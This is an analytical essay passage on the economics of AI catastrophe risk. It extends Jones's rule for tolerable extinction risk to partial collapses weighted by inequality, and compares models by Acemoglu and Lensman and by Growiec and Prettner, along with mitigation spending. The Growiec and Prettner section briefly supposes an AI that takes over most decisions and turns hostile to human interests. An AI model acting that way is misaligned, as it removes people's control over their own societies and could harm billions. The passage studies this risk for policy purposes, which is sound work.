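An analyst with a value for the extinction-equivalent (R) can add partial catastrophes to a rule that Jones derived for extinction alone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that speeds up growth while people use it but might kill everyone in any year of use. Society has to decide whether to switch it on and when to switch it off.

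### Jones's rule for extinction

One more year of use raises everyone's consumption permanently by a fraction g. It also brings a probability δ of ending the world, which would cost people v years of consumption for each year of life they lose. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Population size and the discount rate cancel out, because the growth and the loss both affect everyone and last forever. To favor AI, Jones sets g at 10% a year, far above the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He sets v at 6, the American value described earlier. The highest acceptable risk is then 10% / 6, or 1.67% a year.

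Small changes in the annual risk can therefore change the decision. At 2% a year, Jones's planner never switches the AI on. At 1%, the planner switches it on but stops when v reaches 10, because people have more to lose as they get richer. How long that takes depends on η (his γ). At η = 1, v rises so slowly that the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At η = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% and 2% annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

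In his second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI, instead of facing a risk every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
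| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At η = 2, even infinite consumption hardly raises the cutoff, because utility has an upper limit and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives raise the cutoff a lot. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer.

That result depends on Jones's assumption that losing 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, the lives saved by medicine justify less risk of it. Discounting the future less can, on its own, make the model accept more risk. With infinite consumption and longer lives, it raises the cutoff above 90%, because longer lives also mean more people alive in every later generation.

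In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) made each additional person count for less when the population is already large. With AI doubling population growth to 2% a year, the acceptable risk fell from 52% to 36% under a mild version of this change and to 8% under a stronger one. Nobody has reviewed the post, but it shows how much of the tolerance for risk comes from treating twice as many people as twice as good.

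### Adding the partial collapse

Let δE be the yearly risk of extinction and δC the yearly risk of a partial catastrophe. Since R measures the second disaster in units of the first, the rule becomes:

(δE + R × δC) × v ≤ g

The collapse in the invented world is a permanent loss of 10% in the rich country and 40% in the poor one. If each life is worth a multiple of the person's own consumption, this collapse has an R of 3.1% without weights, 7.2% at η = 1 and 10.9% at η = 2. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year in both countries, and a collapse is five times as likely as extinction, slightly above the ratio of 4.6 implied by the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The cutoff for extinction risk then falls from 1.67% to 1.44% without weights, 1.23% at η = 1 and 1.08% at η = 2.

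The next table varies the ratio, which was about 3 in the AI experts' forecasts, about 20 in those of the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, and about 50 in the forecasts for nuclear weapons.

| Collapses for each extinction | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.53% | 1.37% | 1.26% |
| 5 | 1.44% | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| 20 | 1.03% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
| 50 | 0.65% | 0.36% | 0.26% |

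At a ratio of 3 or 5, the collapse lowers the cutoff by at most about a third, which is small compared with the disagreement about how likely extinction is. At a ratio of 20 or more, the collapse becomes the main reason for caution if the analyst uses equity weights.

But the ratio and R describe different disasters. Forecasters were asked about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, while the invented collapse kills nobody. If the collapse also killed 10% of people in each country, the cutoffs at a ratio of five would be 1.02%, 0.91% and 0.84%, and the deaths would lower the cutoff more than the weights do. If nobody died and both countries recovered fully after ten years, the cutoffs would be 1.62%, 1.57% and 1.52%, barely below Jones's original figure.

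The collapse has a larger effect on how long the planner keeps using AI. If a 5% yearly risk of collapse is added to Jones's 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss from the collapse at η = 1 cancels about 2 of the 10 percentage points of growth, so the planner stops when v reaches 7.9 instead of 10. Because v rises slowly at η = 1, the planner stops much earlier. A planner who considers only extinction runs the AI for 40 years. Counting the collapse in dollars cuts this to 31 years, and weighting it cuts it to about 18, if no collapse has happened by then. At η = 2, the run shrinks from 4.5 years to one year.

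Eighteen years at a 5% annual risk still makes a collapse more likely than not. Anyone who finds that reckless has a reason to doubt η = 1 as a guide to deciding what risks to take with whole societies, even if it seems right for comparing a rich person's dollar with a poor person's.

### Weighting the gains as well

In the figures so far, both countries grow at the same rate, and the weights apply to that growth as well as to the losses. Weighting only the losses would mix weighted and unweighted amounts, which is the mistake described earlier.

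The cutoff would then depend on the reference income. With five collapses for each extinction and η = 1, the cutoff would be 0.34% at a reference income of $40,000 and 3.4% at $4,000. If the growth is weighted too, the cutoff is 1.23% at either reference income.

Using weights on both sides also shows how much depends on who gets the growth.

| Yearly growth from AI | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
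|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both countries | 1.44% | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| 10% in the rich country, 5% in the poor one | 1.24% | 0.74% | 0.55% |
| 10% in the rich country only | 1.03% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 10% in the poor country only | 0.41% | 0.98% | 1.05% |

If only the rich country grows, the cutoff at η = 1 is a quarter of the unweighted one. Four fifths of humanity would face the risk without benefiting from the growth. If only the poor country grows, weighting more than doubles the cutoff. Which country grows affects the cutoff far more than whether the collapse is weighted or counted in dollars.

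If the rich country's government counted only its own citizens, who lose 10% in a collapse, it would accept an extinction risk of about 1.5% a year. When growth goes only to the rich country, that is six times the risk a planner who counted everyone would accept at η = 1. The difference comes entirely from leaving out the other 4 billion people.

Medical progress would enter the rule in a similar way. In Jones's simple model, only the sum of extinction risk and ordinary mortality matters, so cutting yearly mortality by half a percentage point offsets half a percentage point of extinction risk. If AI did this in both countries, the cutoff at η = 1 would rise from 1.23% to 1.60%. If only the rich country got the new treatments, it would rise only to 1.30%. The case for accepting AI risk in exchange for cures therefore depends partly on whether the poor country would get them too.

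### Would poorer people accept more risk?

Jones expects poorer people to accept more extinction risk for growth, and his formula implies the same. At η = 1, v falls from 6 at $40,000 to 3.7 at $4,000, so for 10% growth the poorer person would accept an extinction risk of up to 2.7% a year, compared with 1.67% for the richer one.

Jones's model has no partial catastrophe. If we add a collapse that is five times as likely as extinction and takes 40% of the poorer person's consumption, that person's cutoff for acceptable risk falls from 2.7% to 1.6%. The richer person loses 10% of consumption, and their cutoff falls from 1.67% to 1.53%, so nearly all of the poorer person's extra tolerance disappears. If people in Malawi were surveyed on whether they would accept some danger for faster growth, their answers could be quite different depending on whether the danger was everyone's death or a decade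 without fuel and fertiliser.

At η = 2, the formula again gives the poorer person's life a negative value, so it can't provide a sensible cutoff.

### How the value of life changes the cutoff

The rule above assumes that a year of life is worth six times a person's own consumption. The next table compares this assumption with the other ways of valuing lives, using equal growth of 10% and five collapses for each extinction. The average income in the invented world is $11,200.

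| How lives are valued | Counting extinction only | Counting the collapse too |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of own consumption, η = 1 | 1.67% | 1.23% |
| Multiple of own consumption, η = 2 | 1.67% | 1.08% |
| One utility function, η = 1 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Every life at the $40,000 value, η = 2 | 13.7% | 2.5% |
| Every life at the $11,200 value, η = 2 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Every life at the $4,000 value, η = 2 | 1.4% | 0.9% |

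If every life is given the richer person's value and η = 2, weighting raises the cutoff to 2.5%, above Jones's original 1.67%, even though R is 89% and the collapse looks almost as bad as extinction. The cutoff rises because growth for poor people gets the same weight as their losses. A 10% rise in the poorer person's consumption is $400, but it counts as much as $40,000 would for the richer person. That $40,000 is a sixth of the value placed on a year of the poorer person's life, so the calculation implies that the rise would be worth a one in six chance of death.

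Valuing every life by what someone on $4,000 would give up for safety lowers the cutoff from 2.5% to 0.9%, so the 2.5% figure is not a reason to take more risk on behalf of the poor.

So equity weights don't always favour caution. In this example, they favour it if each life is valued at a multiple of the person's own consumption and everyone shares in the growth. An analyst who reports a weighted cutoff should say how they valued lives, as with R, and also who gets the growth.

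### When society cannot switch back

Jones's planner can stop using AI at any time, but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what happens when stopping may be impossible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 review, discusses both models as work that makes AI risk part of the decision about growth. The disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model need not kill anyone. Their examples of harm include mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production.

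In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. If it does, the damage grows with its capabilities, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back to the old one. They give the example of schools that adopt language models and then can't get students to stop using them.

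Waiting has a benefit here that it lacks in Jones's model, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Adoption should therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and extend to others as confidence grows. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output from using it this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

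Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. As an invented example, suppose the new technology produces 10% more than the old one but, after a disaster, does damage worth one and a half times its output. If a disaster is coming, it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a sector using the new technology then has an even chance of being stuck with it. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, then under their condition adoption is worthwhile when the chance that a disaster is coming is below 3.3%. If it improves by 4% a year, the limit falls to 2.3%. In Jones's rule, a higher g always raises the acceptable risk. The results differ because a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves people living with a harmful technology that keeps getting more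 powerful.

The model has no natural place for equity weights, since its single household values every dollar equally. Weights could still change which sectors it implies should adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage, and that a sector can be profitable for its users while doing great harm to others. AI that trades grain might be an example. If its failure would mostly raise food prices in poor importing countries, the loss could be modest in dollars but large after weighting, and the sector would move later in the order of adoption.

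Acemoglu and Lensman show that setting a separate tax for each sector could lead firms to follow the best path. A government that can't set such taxes can still improve the outcome by banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Regulators in New York or London would need some reason to count harm in Lagos when deciding which sectors are the most dangerous.

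### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions than Jones. They consider an AI that takes over most important decisions and might be hostile to human interests from the start or become hostile later. In their preferred case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and η (their θ) is 1.5. A planner should then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff is 45% at η = 1 and about 0.001% at η = 2. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner rejects AI.

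Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk and Jones's comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Using Jones's value in the same scenario raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Evidence on what people pay for safety supports a value much closer to Jones's, which is a reason to be less confident in the 0.28% figure.

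The same choice would make partial catastrophes almost irrelevant. If a year of life is worth 430 years of consumption, permanently losing 40% of one's consumption is only about 0.13% as bad as dying. In Jones's calibration, the same loss is closer to 10% as bad. A model can therefore imply extreme caution about extinction while giving very little weight to a collapse that ruins billions of people.

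Growiec and Prettner describe one disaster that could leave survivors. An AI that runs the whole economy might stop working, and people who no longer understood their own machines would have to rebuild with the skills they had left, possibly amid violence. Growiec and Prettner say this may or may not threaten humanity's existence, but they don't calculate how much harm it would do. They also note that they probably underestimate the harm from an AI with the wrong goals, because their calculations leave out inequality aversion.

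### Spending money to lower the risk

A government can also spend money to reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper on mitigation, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making extinction less likely. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

His main case has a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in about two thirds of them.

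In almost all of the remaining third of runs, optimal spending is zero, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, it is zero when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, which would make optimal spending zero in Jones's model. The AI experts' median of 1.1% would justify spending a great deal.

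Adding partial catastrophes increases the amount worth spending to reduce AI risk. Suppose the invented collapse is five times as likely as extinction and the same spending reduces both risks by the same proportion. Jones's formula then gives 17.4% of GDP without equity weights and 20.5% with weights at η = 2, the value he uses. The increase is modest for the same reason that the cutoff fell only modestly. The calculation also assumes that research meant to stop AI from killing everyone would stop it from crashing banks and power grids. Some of that research might do both, such as work on keeping agents within their instructions.

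### Making the poor country harder to hurt

Governments could also lower R itself by helping people get through a collapse if one happens. In a poor country, that might mean spare transformers, grain stores, clinics that can work without a network, and offline copies of the lists of people who need cash.

Suppose such spending halved the poor country's loss in the hypothetical collapse, from 40% to 20%. The table shows how far R would fall. It also shows what cut in extinction risk would do as much good if collapse were five times as likely as extinction.

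| | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R before the spending | 3.1% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| R after the spending | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Equally valuable cut in extinction risk | 5% | 19% | 34% |

The weights make a large practical difference here. An analyst who adds up dollars would find resilience about as useful as lowering the risk of extinction by a twentieth, and might reasonably fund AI safety research instead. At η = 1, resilience is as useful as lowering that risk by almost a fifth. If the collapse would end after ten years anyway, the figures drop to about 1%, 3% and 6%, so the case for resilience is strongest for disasters from which poor countries wouldn't recover.

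The amount worth spending on protection depends on who pays for it. If a ten-year collapse has a 0.1% chance of starting each year, halving the loss is worth about $11.50 a year to the person on $4,000, ignoring discounting. At η = 1, a planner who counts everyone equally would take up to ten times that, or $115 a year, from someone on $40,000 to provide the same protection. A programme that costs $50 a person each year would therefore be worth funding from rich countries but not from the poor country's own budget.

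These calculations assume the halving can be achieved, which may be hard. The high returns to cash support described earlier apply to local disasters, when banks and phone networks mostly still work. Grain stores and spare parts would help after a flood or a war as well as an AI failure, so they are a safer purchase than equipment designed for one kind of attack.

Making the poor country more resilient also raises the extinction risk that Jones's rule accepts. At η = 1, halving the poor country's loss raises the acceptable risk from 1.23% to 1.43% a year. A planner who followed the rule to its limit would respond by running more dangerous AI, and the higher chance of being killed would offset some of the poor country's added protection against collapse. A government that paid for grain stores to make its people safer would have to leave the limit on extinction risk unchanged to keep the full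 benefit.
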